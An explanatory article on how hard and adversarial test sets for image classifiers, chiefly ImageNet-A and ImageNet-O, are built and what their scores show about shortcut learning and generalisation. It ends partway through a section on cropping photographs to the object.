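# Hard and adversarial test sets for image classifiers: how they are built and what they show about generalisation

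## What a benchmark score is taken to show, and how a classifier can earn it with a shortcut

An image classifier is a model that assigns an image one label from a fixed list of classes, such as "whippet" or "freight car". Current classifiers are neural networks that learn their decision rule from a large set of labelled examples. Researchers evaluate a classifier on a test set, which consists of labelled images kept out of training, and its score is how often it gives the right label. A hard test set is one that researchers build or select so that classifiers do badly on it. They do this because they worry that a high score on an ordinary test set may not show that a classifier recognises the objects in the images. A network can answer "cow" because the photograph shows grass, and if nearly all the cows in the test set stand on grass, it will score as well as if it had recognised the animal.

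Most of this work builds on ImageNet-1k, the 1,000-class version of the ImageNet benchmark, which was used in an annual competition from 2010. In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues describe how they built it. They searched for each class name and its synonyms on several image search engines, repeated the queries in other languages, and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to confirm that each picture showed the object. They kept an image only if a convincing majority of the workers agreed. The version in use since 2012 has 1,281,167 training images, a validation set of 50,000 images (50 per class) and a test set of 100,000 images. The organisers keep the test labels secret, so most papers use the validation set as a test set and report accuracy on that. Each image has a single label, even if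 it shows several things.

Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the model's first choice is the correct label. The competition used a less strict measure, top-5, which counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the model's five best guesses. The reported error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015, and much of the field treated that fall as progress on image classification in general. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) examines whether that conclusion was justified, and the way it divides the question is also useful for hard test sets.

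### From a score to an expected error

Few people care about 50,000 particular photographs. The score on them matters because, under some conditions, it estimates how the classifier would do on photographs that nobody has tested. For a classifier $f$ and an evaluation set $D_e$ of images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, the empirical error is

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{|D_e|}\sum_{(x_i,\,y_i)\in D_e} \ell\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big).$$

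For top-1 scoring, $\ell$ is 0 when the first choice is right and 1 when it is wrong, so top-1 accuracy is simply $1-\hat{R}(f)$. The quantity of interest is the expected error,

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{X,Y}\big[\ell(f(X),\,Y)\big],$$

which is the average error over the whole population of images and labels from which the evaluation images came. Freiesleben and Zezulka list three conditions that together let the empirical error stand in for the expected one:

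1. The evaluation data are independent of the model. Training on the test images breaks this condition outright. Years of keeping whichever designs scored best on the same test set strain it more quietly.
2. The evaluation images are independent draws from one fixed distribution (the "i.i.d." assumption, for independent and identically distributed).
3. There are enough of them.

ImageNet as a whole easily meets the size condition. A model with 80% accuracy on 50,000 independent images has a 95% margin of error of about 0.35 percentage points. For a single class, which has 50 validation images, the margin at the same accuracy is about 11 points, so claims about how a model handles one class are much less certain than claims about its overall accuracy.

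The i.i.d. condition is central to what follows because it determines the population to which the score applies. For ImageNet, that population is roughly the pictures that search engines returned for its queries and that crowd workers agreed on. This is not the same population as, say, photographs of whippets in general, so a sound estimate of accuracy on ImageNet's pictures may be a poor guide to accuracy on whippet photographs.

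### What else people take the score to show

External validity is the degree to which a result on one test set holds for other images, classes or tasks. *Making Intelligence* (2022), which compares machine-learning benchmarks with IQ tests, describes it as how a study's findings relate to phenomena outside the study's dataset, and adds that testing on a different distribution covers only one kind of external validity. Freiesleben and Zezulka, who also draw on psychological testing, argue that a score supports an inference only when combined with stated assumptions, and that wider inferences require defending more assumptions.

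They separate three steps. A *generalisation* inference goes from the test images to further images from the same distribution, and requires the conditions above. An *extrapolation* inference goes from one benchmark to other relevant benchmarks. It requires that performance stay stable when the images or classes change, and that scores on one metric be informative about scores on others. A *conceptualisation* inference goes from benchmarks to the task itself, here image classification. It requires that the benchmark capture what matters in the task, that the images represent their classes properly, and that the metric reflect what counts as doing well.

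The last of these steps partly concerns meaning, so evidence about other datasets cannot settle it, as top-5 scoring shows. Freiesleben and Zezulka imagine a photograph of a dog sitting in a street, labelled "miniature schnauzer". A model whose five guesses are that breed, a tiger, a pirate, a shovel and a fan gets full marks. A model that guesses two other schnauzer breeds, a terrier, a mailbox and a street sign gets nothing, although its answers are far more sensible. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) finds a related problem in how the data were collected. Its human studies trace how ImageNet's crowd-sourced pipeline pulls the benchmark away from the real task and introduces biases that leading models exploit.

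*REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for science that uses machine learning, distinguishes the external validity of claims about a learned model from that of claims about the learning algorithm that produced it. Images that one trained network misclassifies are evidence of a weakness in that network. To conclude that an architecture or training method has the same weakness, researchers have to train more than one network with it.

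Someone who cites a benchmark score usually has one or more of three claims in mind, and it pays to keep them apart:

- An *accuracy* holds elsewhere. A model with 80% on ImageNet will get about 80% on other photographs of the same classes.
- A *ranking* holds elsewhere. If model A beats model B on ImageNet, it will beat B on other images too, whatever the absolute figures.
- The model uses the *intended cues*. A cue is any property of an image that helps to predict its label, such as shape, texture or background, and the claim is that the model relies on those that belong to the object.

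None of these claims guarantees the next. If every model loses 15 points on a new set of photographs, the accuracy claim fails but the ranking claim holds, which is roughly the pattern Freiesleben and Zezulka find for ImageNet. Accuracy and ranking can both carry over to a second benchmark even if every model relies on backgrounds, as long as the second benchmark has the same backgrounds. And a model that relies entirely on the animal's shape may still lose accuracy on dark or blurred pictures, where the shape is hard to make out. So a drop in score under a distribution shift (a difference between the training and test images) refutes the accuracy claim for the new images, but doesn't by itself show which cues the model uses.

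### Shortcut learning

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. Its toy example is a three-layer network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network does very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy falls to chance when stars and moons can appear in any of the four positions, because it had learned to use their location and ignore their appearance.

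They sort decision rules by the tests that the rules pass, each group lying inside the one before:

1. *All possible rules*, including useless ones. "Say star whenever there is a white pixel" fails even on the training pictures, since moons have white pixels too.
2. *Rules that fit the training pictures.* Some of these only overfit: they give the right answers for the training pictures and break down on fresh ones from the same source.
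3. *Rules that also pass an i.i.d. test*, that is, a test on fresh pictures from the same distribution. In the toy case at least three rules get this far: going by shape, going by location, and counting white pixels, which works because the moons are smaller than the stars.
4. *Rules that also pass out-of-distribution tests*, where the pictures differ systematically from the training data. Here only the rule based on shape, the intended solution, remains.

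A shortcut is a decision rule that works on test images drawn from the same distribution as the training images but fails on images from other distributions. An ordinary benchmark is an i.i.d. test, so it cannot distinguish shortcuts from rules that generalise. Making it larger does not help, because the added pictures contain the same correlations. An out-of-distribution test can expose a shortcut, but only if it breaks the cue that the shortcut uses. For example, randomising the size of the objects defeats a rule that counts pixels but not one that uses location. Passing one hard test set therefore rules out only one family of shortcuts, and the model may still fail tests that nobody has run yet.

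The weak point in the scheme is the word "intended". Geirhos and colleagues concede that people can disagree about which solution is intended. That hardly matters for stars and moons, but it matters more for another of their examples, a picture of a cat with its fur replaced by elephant skin. Standard networks label the picture "elephant", and because skin is part of an elephant, a person might find that label defensible for such an odd image. A narrower definition avoids this dispute by treating a shortcut as a decision rule that works on the benchmark but fails when a cue that is not part of the object, such as the grass around a cow, stops matching the label.

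Networks learn such rules partly because of the data. Cows do graze on grass, so a large, representative collection of cow photographs will contain the correlation, and Geirhos and colleagues argue that collecting more photographs does not remove it. The training objective also contributes, because it rewards any feature that separates the classes in the training set, whether or not that feature defines the object. Architecture also affects which shortcuts a network can learn. The toy network could classify by location because each of its units connects to every pixel, whereas a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, could not have taken that shortcut.

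One classifier detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, in some cases from a metal token visible on the scan, and to combine that with how common pneumonia was there. Newer architectures also learn shortcuts. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) lists watermarks and secondary objects among the recurring artefacts that these networks use, and *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) reports spurious correlations for the classes "freight car" and "hummingbird" inside a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. Finding such an association inside a network does not establish how often the network's answers depend on it. Measuring that requires images that show the cue without the object, or the object without the cue.

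### Cows on grass, camels on sand

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) describe the standard example, a thought experiment, in *Invariant Risk Minimization*. In it, most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a network trained to tell cows from camels learns to tell pasture from desert instead. They call a correlation spurious when we do not expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past.

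Suppose a test set has 1,000 photographs, 500 of cows and 500 of camels, with 95% of the animals on their usual background. That gives 475 cows on grass and 25 on sand, and 475 camels on sand and 25 on grass. A classifier that uses only the background, labelling grass "cow" and sand "camel", gets 950 right. On a balanced set of the same size, where half the cows and half the camels stand on each background, it gets 500 right. On a reversed set, where 95% of the animals stand on the wrong background, it gets 50 right. A second classifier that uses only the animal's shape, and is right 90% of the time on any background, gets about 900 right on each of the three sets.

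| Test set | Animals on their usual background | Background-only classifier | Shape-only classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95% | 95% | 90% |
| Balanced | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| Reversed | 5% | 5% | 90% |

Each figure for the background-only classifier is correct for its own population, so the bottom row is no more valid than the top row. If the images in each set are a fair sample of such a population, all three sets meet the generalisation conditions and properly estimate an expected error. A user whose own photographs show 99% of the animals on their usual background would see 99% accuracy, higher than any figure in the table. The 5% would estimate accuracy in use only if the classifier were used on photographs that mostly show animals on unusual backgrounds, such as cows on beaches.

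More generally, if a share $p$ of images has the usual background, a classifier's accuracy is

$$A(p) = p\,a_{\text{match}} + (1-p)\,a_{\text{mismatch}},$$

where $a_{\text{match}}$ and $a_{\text{mismatch}}$ are its accuracies on images with the usual and the unusual background. For the background-only classifier these are 1 and 0, so $A(p)=p$. A hard test set can supply $a_{\text{mismatch}}$, and anyone who also knows $a_{\text{match}}$ and $p$ for the intended use can work out the accuracy to expect there. The calculation assumes that the mismatched images in the hard set are typical of mismatched images at large. If someone picked them because a model failed on them, they are not.

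The low scores are some evidence about cues, and the reversed set provides more of it than the balanced one. Random guessing would score 50% on both. A score of 5%, far below chance, requires a rule that tracks something in the image. On the balanced set, that dependence shows up only if one splits the score by background (100% on one half, 0% on the other). The ranking claim also fails here. The background-only classifier ranks first on the ordinary set, but the order flips once fewer than 90% of the animals appear against their usual backgrounds.

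There is a respectable reason to care about the worst row anyway. Arjovsky and colleagues treat each way of collecting data as an "environment" $e$, with its own expected error $R^e(f)$, and take as their target the largest error over all the environments in view,

$$R^{\text{OOD}}(f) = \max_{e} R^e(f).$$

Over the three sets above, that figure is 95% for the background-only classifier and 10% for the other. Someone who does not know where a classifier will be used, or who cannot accept a bad failure anywhere, may well want the maximum. But it does not measure how often the classifier will be right next month.

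In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran photographs of cows through ClarifAI, a commercial tagging service. It tagged a cow in a pasture as "cow" with a confidence of 0.99, but its top five tags for cows by the sea included "water" and "beach" and no cow. These few pictures are illustrations and don't give a failure rate. The paper also reports error rates on pictures from camera traps, which are fixed cameras that photograph passing animals automatically. A network trained on ten locations had a top-1 error of 19.06% on new pictures from those locations and 41.04% on pictures from nine others in the same region, with the same kinds of animals. Cropping the pictures to the animal, which removes most of the background, lowered the errors to 8.14% and 19.56%. This cut the gap from 22 points to 11, but the error at new locations was still more than double the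 error at the training locations. Background probably accounts for some of the loss, and lighting and camera type, which also change from place to place, may account for some of the rest.

The Waterbirds dataset matches the arithmetic more closely. Researchers still used it in 2026, for instance in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026). Its makers cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of water or land. According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), 95% of the waterbirds in the training data appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land, while the validation and test sets split each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds. A network that used only the background would get every mismatched bird wrong. In *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022), ordinary training gave an accuracy of 60% on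 the minority groups, the birds on the wrong background. That is poor for a choice between two classes but well above zero, because real networks mix cues and a background-only classifier is the extreme case.

### Choosing images and perturbing pixels

"Adversarial" has two meanings in this literature, and the better-known one concerns tiny changes to pixels. An attacker takes an image $x$ that a model classifies correctly and looks for a change $\delta$, too small for a person to notice, that raises the model's error as far as possible:

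$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} \ell\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big).$$

The bound $\varepsilon$ limits the size of the change under some measure of distance $p$. The resulting image is made to fool a model, usually with the help of that same model. An adversarially *chosen* image is an ordinary, unaltered photograph that the adversary picks from a large collection.

Computed perturbations and selected photographs differ in how well they fool other models. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) cite earlier work in which most perturbations computed against one model fooled only models of the same family. The photographs they selected using the errors of one network type lowered accuracy in every model family they tried. Selected photographs are therefore better evidence of weaknesses that many models share, and such images also occur without an attacker. The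 two kinds are not entirely separate, however. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that perturbations work at least partly by altering patterns that people cannot see but that do predict the label in the training data, which would make perturbations related to shortcuts.

Researchers can build a hard test set without adversarial perturbations in several ways. They can keep photographs that a classifier gets wrong, as in ImageNet-A, or photograph objects at varied rotations, from varied viewpoints and against varied backgrounds, as in ObjectNet. They can change one cue in an existing picture, by swapping the background or giving one object the texture of another, or degrade the picture with noise and blur, as in ImageNet-C. They can also search for failures by generating candidate images, by finding images on which two models disagree, or by asking people to try to fool a model. Geirhos and colleagues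 say that any such test should have a clear shift away from the training data and a well-defined right answer, and that most current models should struggle with it. The last requirement is a sensible way to spend limited effort, but it also means that a low average score partly reflects how the images were chosen, and that the set will need replacing as models improve.

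## Keeping the photographs a classifier gets wrong: ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O

Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-A by running classifiers on a large collection of photographs and choosing from the ones they got wrong. Its 7,500 photographs each show an object from one of the ImageNet classes. Their companion set, ImageNet-O, contains 2,000 pictures of things that belong to none of the 1,000 classes but that a classifier still labels with high confidence.

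A failure screen is a selection rule that keeps an image only if one or more models, called filter models, get it wrong. The images it keeps are survivors. In *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks*, Basart (2021), who helped make ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O, argues that screening removes photographs that a classifier can get right using simple spurious cues, so accuracy on the survivors shows how well a classifier does without those cues. That conclusion depends on what the screen actually removes.

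### From 81,413 dragonflies to 80

Hendrycks and colleagues first picked 200 of the 1,000 classes, choosing them so that any mistake would be serious. Mistaking a Persian cat for a candle, for example, reveals much more about a classifier than mistaking a Norwich terrier for a Norfolk terrier. They left out rare classes ("snow leopard"), classes whose appearance has changed a lot since 2012 ("iPod"), abstract classes ("spiral") and classes that are usually in the background of a picture ("valley"). They also removed classes that tend to overlap with others, keeping "bee" but not "honeycomb", "bee house" or "bee eater".

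The makers collected candidate images from iNaturalist, where users upload and label photographs of wildlife, and Flickr, a photo-sharing site with user-written tags. They preferred these labels to a search engine's results because a search engine may rank pictures with a convolutional network, which could push down the pictures that such networks get wrong. Basart also lists DuckDuckGo, a search engine, as a source, so this safeguard covers only part of the pool. The pool had to be large because screening only ImageNet's own test images would have left some classes with no images after the first round.

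Both filter models are ResNet-50s, convolutional networks with 50 layers that were in wide use at the time. Both learned from ImageNet-1k. The makers then fine-tuned one of them (that is, trained it further) on the 200 chosen classes. They left the other as it was and simply ignored its outputs for the remaining 800 classes. A network of this kind computes a raw score $z_k(x)$, called a logit, for each class $k$, and converts the logits into confidences that add up to 1:

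$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{z_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{200} e^{z_j(x)}}.$$

Each filter model classifies ten crops of every photograph (by convention the four corners and the centre, plus a mirror image of each). A photograph $x$ with correct label $y$ survives only if, for both filter models $m$ and all ten crops $x_c$,

$$\arg\max_k\, p^{(m)}_k(x_c) \neq y, \qquad\text{and}\qquad p^{(m)}_y(x) \le 0.15.$$

A single correct answer in twenty attempts is enough to remove a photograph, and so is a confidence above 15% in the correct class. For many of the remaining photographs, the classifier gives a wrong answer with very high confidence, though the rule does not require this.

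Some confusions, such as Persian cat with lynx, turned up far more often than others. The makers wanted a wide range of errors, so they limited each confusion to 15 appearances on the shortlist. In the last step, graduate students spent several months labelling photographs for both sets. They memorised the class names so that they would notice if a photograph contained a second object from the list. They kept a photograph only if it showed a single, recognisable instance of its class, though some wrong labels remained.

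The paper gives the counts for dragonflies:

| Stage | Photographs left | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Download from iNaturalist | 81,413 | – |
| First ResNet-50 filter | 8,925 | 11% |
| Shortlist | 1,452 | 16% |
| Selection by hand | 80 | 5.5% |

About one photograph in a thousand made it into ImageNet-A, although the makers say they could have chosen hundreds more from the shortlist. The 11% in the second row means that ResNet-50 classified nearly nine in ten of iNaturalist's dragonflies correctly under this lenient standard, so an ordinary dragonfly photograph from that site was not especially hard. Most of the final set's difficulty therefore comes from the selection rather than from the new source.

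The cap on confusions also makes the errors in ImageNet-A more varied. If no wrong answer could appear more than 15 times, a shortlist of 1,452 dragonflies must include at least 97 different wrong answers. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the failures in ImageNet-A as pervasive and diverse. Networks did make all these mistakes, but the cap guaranteed some of the diversity. How often an error occurs in ImageNet-A is therefore a poor guide to how often it occurs in the pool, let alone in use.

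### ImageNet-O: pictures that belong to no class

A classifier with a fixed list of classes cannot output "none of these". Given an unfamiliar image, it can at best report low confidence, which a user can treat as a warning. Researchers call the task of spotting such images out-of-distribution detection. Earlier tests of it for ImageNet classifiers used random noise, coloured blobs, texture samples or photographs of scenes. A detector could pick out some of these from local pixel patterns alone.

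For ImageNet-O, Hendrycks and colleagues wanted pictures that looked like ordinary ImageNet-1k images but showed subjects outside its classes. They took ImageNet-22K, a much larger collection gathered in the same way, and removed everything that belonged to ImageNet-1k. They ran a ResNet-50 on the rest, kept the pictures it assigned to an ImageNet-1k class with high confidence, and chose 2,000 of them by hand. The subjects include "photosphere" and "verdigris". Basart advises against using ImageNet-O to test models trained on ImageNet-22K, because the task becomes trivial for them.

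The score rests on an anomaly score for each image, which is the negative of the network's highest confidence:

$$s(x) = -\max_k p_k(x).$$

A picture that the network labels with 99% confidence gets an anomaly score of −0.99, and one that it labels with 40% confidence gets −0.40, so the less certain answer counts as more anomalous. The test mixes the 2,000 outsiders with 10,000 ImageNet validation photographs, 50 from each of 200 familiar classes. It then ranks all 12,000 images by anomaly score and flags them from the highest score down. At any cut-off, precision is the share of flagged images that are outsiders, and recall is the share of outsiders that are flagged. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) summarises precision over all levels of recall. It reaches 100% if every outsider ranks above every familiar photograph.

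With a random ranking, precision is about the same at every cut-off, namely the share of outsiders in the mixture:

$$\frac{2{,}000}{2{,}000 + 10{,}000} \approx 16.7\%.$$

That is the chance level, and the lowest possible score is not far below it. Even a detector that ranked every familiar photograph as more anomalous than every outsider would get

$$\frac{1}{2{,}000}\sum_{k=1}^{2{,}000} \frac{k}{10{,}000+k} \approx 8.8\%.$$

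So a score of 15% or 16% means that ranking this particular mixture by the network's confidence is slightly worse than ranking it at random. A ResNet-50 scored 16.2%. Much of that is due to the selection, since the makers chose outsiders to which this type of network gives high confidence, so the score does not show that a ResNet-50's confidence is uninformative about unfamiliar pictures in general. It is more informative that other networks did little better and that other ways of computing the anomaly score hardly helped. An extra branch trained to estimate confidence gave 14.3%. Ranking by the highest logit instead of the highest confidence was slightly worse on average across more than ten models.

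Basart concedes that a classifier trained with a "background" or "other" class might put these images there. He did not test this, because ImageNet has no such class. He also reports that background classes separated familiar from unfamiliar images poorly in his other experiments.

### The original scores

The scores below date from 2019 to 2021, and classifiers trained on web-scale data have since scored much higher. DenseNet-121, a convolutional network with a different design from the filter models, classified 2.16% of ImageNet-A correctly. Networks of this kind get roughly 90% on ordinary ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes, and random guessing would get 0.5%. According to *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021), mainstream networks do even worse on ImageNet-A than on other robustness sets such as ObjectNet and ImageNet-C.

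| Network | ImageNet-A accuracy | ImageNet-O AUPR |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.8% | 15.4% |
| DenseNet-121 | 2.2% | 16.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 2.2% | 16.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 6.1% | 18.0% |
| ResNet-50 with ImageNet-21K pretraining | 11.4% | 21.9% |
| Res2Net-50 | 14.6% | 19.5% |
| DeiT-small | 19.1% | 20.9% |
| Res2Net-152 | 22.4% | 23.9% |
| DeiT-base | 28.2% | 24.8% |

Hendrycks and colleagues trained the ResNet-50 in the table anew, from scratch, and used it as the baseline for changes in training. Adversarial training, which uses perturbed images, lowered its ImageNet-A accuracy from 2.17% to 1.68%. In the first version of the paper, which used a different network, adversarial training raised ImageNet-A accuracy slightly but lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by up to seven points. In neither version did training for robustness to perturbed pixels make the network robust to ImageNet-A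 photographs.

Style transfer changed accuracy even less, adding 0.13 points, or about ten photographs out of 7,500. It repaints the training images with the textures of artworks, so that texture no longer predicts the class and the network has to rely more on shape. Methods that mix or mask training images did somewhat better. CutMix, which pastes a region of one training image into another, was the best of them at 7.3% accuracy.

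Pretraining on more data improved accuracy on ImageNet-A, but the gain depended on the dataset. Pretraining on Places365, a large collection of scenes, left the network at 1.56% after it was then trained on ImageNet-1k. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K, which has about 14 million images in roughly 21,000 classes, raised accuracy to 11.4%. It also raised the ImageNet-O score, but that gain is less meaningful because ImageNet-O's images overlap with ImageNet-21K.

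The largest gains came from changes of architecture. Res2Net-50, a ResNet whose building blocks are replaced with ones that handle features at several scales, scored 14.6%. The largest version tested of DeiT, a vision transformer, which uses no convolutions, scored 28.2%. The makers conclude that better architectures are a promising route to robustness. But architecture may not explain all of DeiT's gain because, as they note, its training also included heavy augmentation, including Mixup, a method that had added about four points to the ResNet-50's score. The comparison also puts the ResNet-50 at a disadvantage, because both filter models were ResNet-50s and the images were chosen because those models got them wrong.

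They also tried training on the hard photographs. They fine-tuned the baseline ResNet-50 on 80% of ImageNet-A and tested it on the remaining 20%. Top-1 accuracy stayed below 2% and top-5 accuracy below 5%, so the model learned almost nothing that carried over to the held-out photographs. The training set had about 6,000 photographs, but that is only 30 for each of the 200 classes, and the cap on confusions spreads them over many different errors. If ImageNet-A mostly exposed a few recurring faults, that many counterexamples should have reduced them at least slightly. The causes may be too varied to fix with so few examples per class, or the weakness may be too deep for any brief retraining, and this experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

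### What transfer shows

The models used for filtering get none of the remaining photographs right, because every photograph they could classify was removed, so their score is uninformative. Hendrycks and colleagues rely instead on transfer, meaning that networks not used in the filtering also misclassify the photographs. If DenseNet-121's mistakes were unrelated to ResNet-50's, filtering with ResNet-50 would have left DenseNet-121's accuracy about the same as on the unfiltered candidates, but it fell to about 2%. The researchers infer that the networks share previously unappreciated weaknesses. They also point out that an attacker who wants to fool an unknown classifier does not need to compute a perturbation, since a photograph that fools a public model will probably work.

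Basart defines transfer as an unseen model doing no significantly better than the filter model. AlexNet and DenseNet-121 meet that definition, but DeiT-base does not, since its accuracy of 28.2% is thirteen times that of a fresh ResNet-50. When the datasets' creators say that their images also transfer to vision transformers, they must mean only that accuracy remains far below its usual level. This is true of every network in the table, but the networks can still differ considerably in how much of the weakness they share.

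Other research makes the transfer less surprising. In *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024) summarise several comparisons of different networks' mistakes. Independently trained models share errors far more often than their accuracies would suggest, and more accurate models mostly err on a subset of the images that less accurate ones get wrong. If this holds for ordinary photographs, the images that one standard network gets wrong will be hard for the rest, almost whichever network is used. In the same survey, convolutional networks' errors closely resembled one another but matched people's errors barely more than chance would predict. This supports the makers' approach, because it suggests that the shared errors are not simply those any observer would make on a poor picture.

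The source of the shared weakness is still unclear. All the networks in the table were trained on ImageNet-1k, most of them on nothing else, so they may have acquired the same weakness from the same pictures, whatever their design. Peychev and colleagues also cite work in which different pretraining data and training objectives made models' errors more diverse, and the gain from ImageNet-21K is consistent with that. The ImageNet-A experiments vary architecture much more than training data, so they are better evidence that a weakness is common than of what causes it.

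### From failing to taking shortcuts

Transfer shows that networks fail on the same photographs. To say that they fail because of shortcuts, one has to know why they fail. Hendrycks and colleagues describe several kinds of failure:

- A network may predict a class whose essential parts are missing. A ResNet-50 called a candle a jack-o'-lantern with 99.94% confidence, although the picture contains no pumpkin and no carved face.
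- It may lean too heavily on colour and texture. One dragonfly became a banana, presumably because of a yellow shovel nearby.
- It may go by things that often accompany an object. Wood suggests nails, snow suggests shovels, leafy branches suggest capuchin monkeys, and a hummingbird feeder suggests a hummingbird.
- It may stretch a class too far. Shadows become sundials, thin radiating lines become harvestman spiders, and a bicycle or even a circle becomes a tricycle.
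- Its answer may be unstable. In successive frames of a swimming alligator the prediction jumped between unrelated classes, and other pictures of the same scene came out as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel.
- The photograph may be poor. A small but sizeable share of the set suffers from fog, defocus, a frame around the picture or plants in front of the object.

Only some of these are shortcuts, which depend on a cue outside the object. The feeder and the nails are clear cases if the explanation is right, and the banana is probably one too. Blur and fog are not shortcuts, because they remove information about the object itself and would also hurt a classifier that relied only on shape. The alligator example shows instability, and it is hard to see which single rule would give "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel" in turn.

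A different problem is that networks label some cars "limousine". Hendrycks and colleagues attribute this to overgeneralising, but add that their 200 classes include neither "car" nor "van". A network that detects a car therefore has few other suitable labels to choose from. Peychev and colleagues treat a similar pattern in ordinary ImageNet as a minor error, where a model gives an object that is not on the list the closest available label.

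Basart says that this account of failures comes from viewing tens of thousands of candidate images. There is no reason to doubt that the patterns are there, but nobody counted how many of the images that survived the filtering show each kind of failure. People who look for a reason after the fact will also usually find one. When a network misclassifies a picture of a nail on a plank, for example, the wood seems an obvious cause whether or not it had any influence.

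For some pictures the makers added Grad-CAM heatmaps. As Basart describes it, the method takes the network's score for the class it predicted, computes how that score responds to changes in the image, and colours the regions that raise it red and those that lower it blue. A red patch on the wood around a nail is better evidence than a guess about what the network responded to, but it does not show whether that was the colour, texture or outline there, or what the network would have answered without the wood. A fair comparison would also need heatmaps for nails that the network classifies correctly, because it may respond to the wood in those pictures too.

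A more basic problem with the claim that screening removes what shortcuts can solve is that the result depends on which cues the filter model uses. In the earlier example of 1,000 photographs of cows and camels, 95% of the animals are on their usual background. If the filter model uses only the background, the survivors are the 50 photographs of animals in the wrong place, which is what the set's makers would want. If the filter model uses only shape and is right 90% of the time on any background, about 100 photographs survive, and about 95 of them show the animal on its usual background. Each filter model scores 0% on its own survivors, but the background-only classifier would score about 95% on the survivors of the shape-only one, so screening with the shape-only model leaves a set that the background shortcut can mostly solve.

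A failure screen therefore removes the images that its filter models classify correctly, whether or not they used a shortcut. How many of the images left in ImageNet-A break a shortcut depends on why ResNet-50s misclassify them, which is what the set is supposed to reveal. Showing that the failures transfer to other models doesn't settle the question, because two classifiers that both rely on shape and both perform poorly on dark pictures would fail on the same images without either using a shortcut.

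Training with style transfer, which weakens a model's reliance on texture, recovered only about ten photographs. If that reliance caused a large part of the failures, the training should have recovered noticeably more. Perhaps texture matters less on ImageNet-A than the examples suggest, or perhaps many of the photographs are hard in more than one way, so that removing one difficulty is not enough for a model to classify them correctly. The second explanation seems quite plausible, because a photograph was kept only if both filter models misclassified it on every crop and assigned low confidence to the correct class.

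Peychev and colleagues estimated how often shortcuts explain errors on ordinary ImageNet photographs by automatically sorting the errors of 962 models. Missing labels on pictures that show several things accounted for up to 60% of top-1 errors. Of the remaining errors, confusions between closely related classes explained up to 88% for living things and up to 50% for man-made objects. They attributed an error to a spurious correlation when the model named a class that is not in the picture but often appears with one that is, such as "ski" for a picture of a ski mask and mountains. For the best models, such correlations explained up to 15% of the errors on man-made objects.

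The share could well be higher in ImageNet-A, whose makers deliberately removed crowded pictures and closely related classes. The 15% figure may also be too low, because it leaves out cases where a network misses an object because its usual surroundings are absent, and because the procedure picks the mildest explanation when several fit. Nor is the figure very reliable, since shortcuts are hard to identify even when people or programs diagnose errors one by one using set definitions. For one large vision transformer, human experts attributed 52 of 378 errors to spurious correlations and the automatic procedure attributed 31, but the two agreed on only 7.

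Changing one thing in a picture and seeing whether the classifier's answer changes gives better evidence of what caused an error. Hendrycks and colleagues do this once, with an image that a network confidently labels "banana". The network correctly classifies every recoloured version they show, so colour plainly made the difference. But this is only one picture from a set of 7,500. Later researchers have cropped and enlarged photographs from the same set and removed their backgrounds.

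## Why the filtered photographs are hard: cropping, zooming and removing the background

Cutting away a photograph's surroundings and running the same network again can test whether the surroundings make it hard. Xiao Li and colleagues did this for ImageNet-A in *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*. They first compared its stingrays and red foxes with those in ordinary ImageNet. The ImageNet-A animals were smaller in the frame, had more clutter around them and sometimes appeared in odd places, such as a stingray on the shore. The researchers then made Grad-CAM heatmaps for 100 random ImageNet-A photographs, using ResNeXt-50, a relative of ResNet-50. The network got 6 right. In about 70% of the photographs it got wrong, the region highlighted for the wrong answer did not overlap the object.

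Small objects, clutter and unusual settings make photographs hard in different ways, and only a network's reliance on the setting is clearly a shortcut. One ImageNet-A photograph labelled "lynx" also contains chairs, so a network that predicts a type of chair has recognised an object that is in the picture.

### Cropping to the object

Ten volunteers drew a box around the labelled object in each photograph. They dropped 127 photographs that showed objects from several classes or whose object they could not recognise even when they knew the label. The other 7,373 photographs, cropped to their boxes, form ImageNet-A-Crop. Li and colleagues ran existing networks on it without further training.

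| Network | Whole photograph | Cropped to the object | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.0% | 25.2% | 25% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 4.8% | 29.4% | 26% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 5.9% | 34.8% | 31% |
| SE-ResNeXt-101 | 14.2% | 38.0% | 28% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 38.1% | 49.3% | 18% |
| EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp | 44.7% | 59.6% | 27% |

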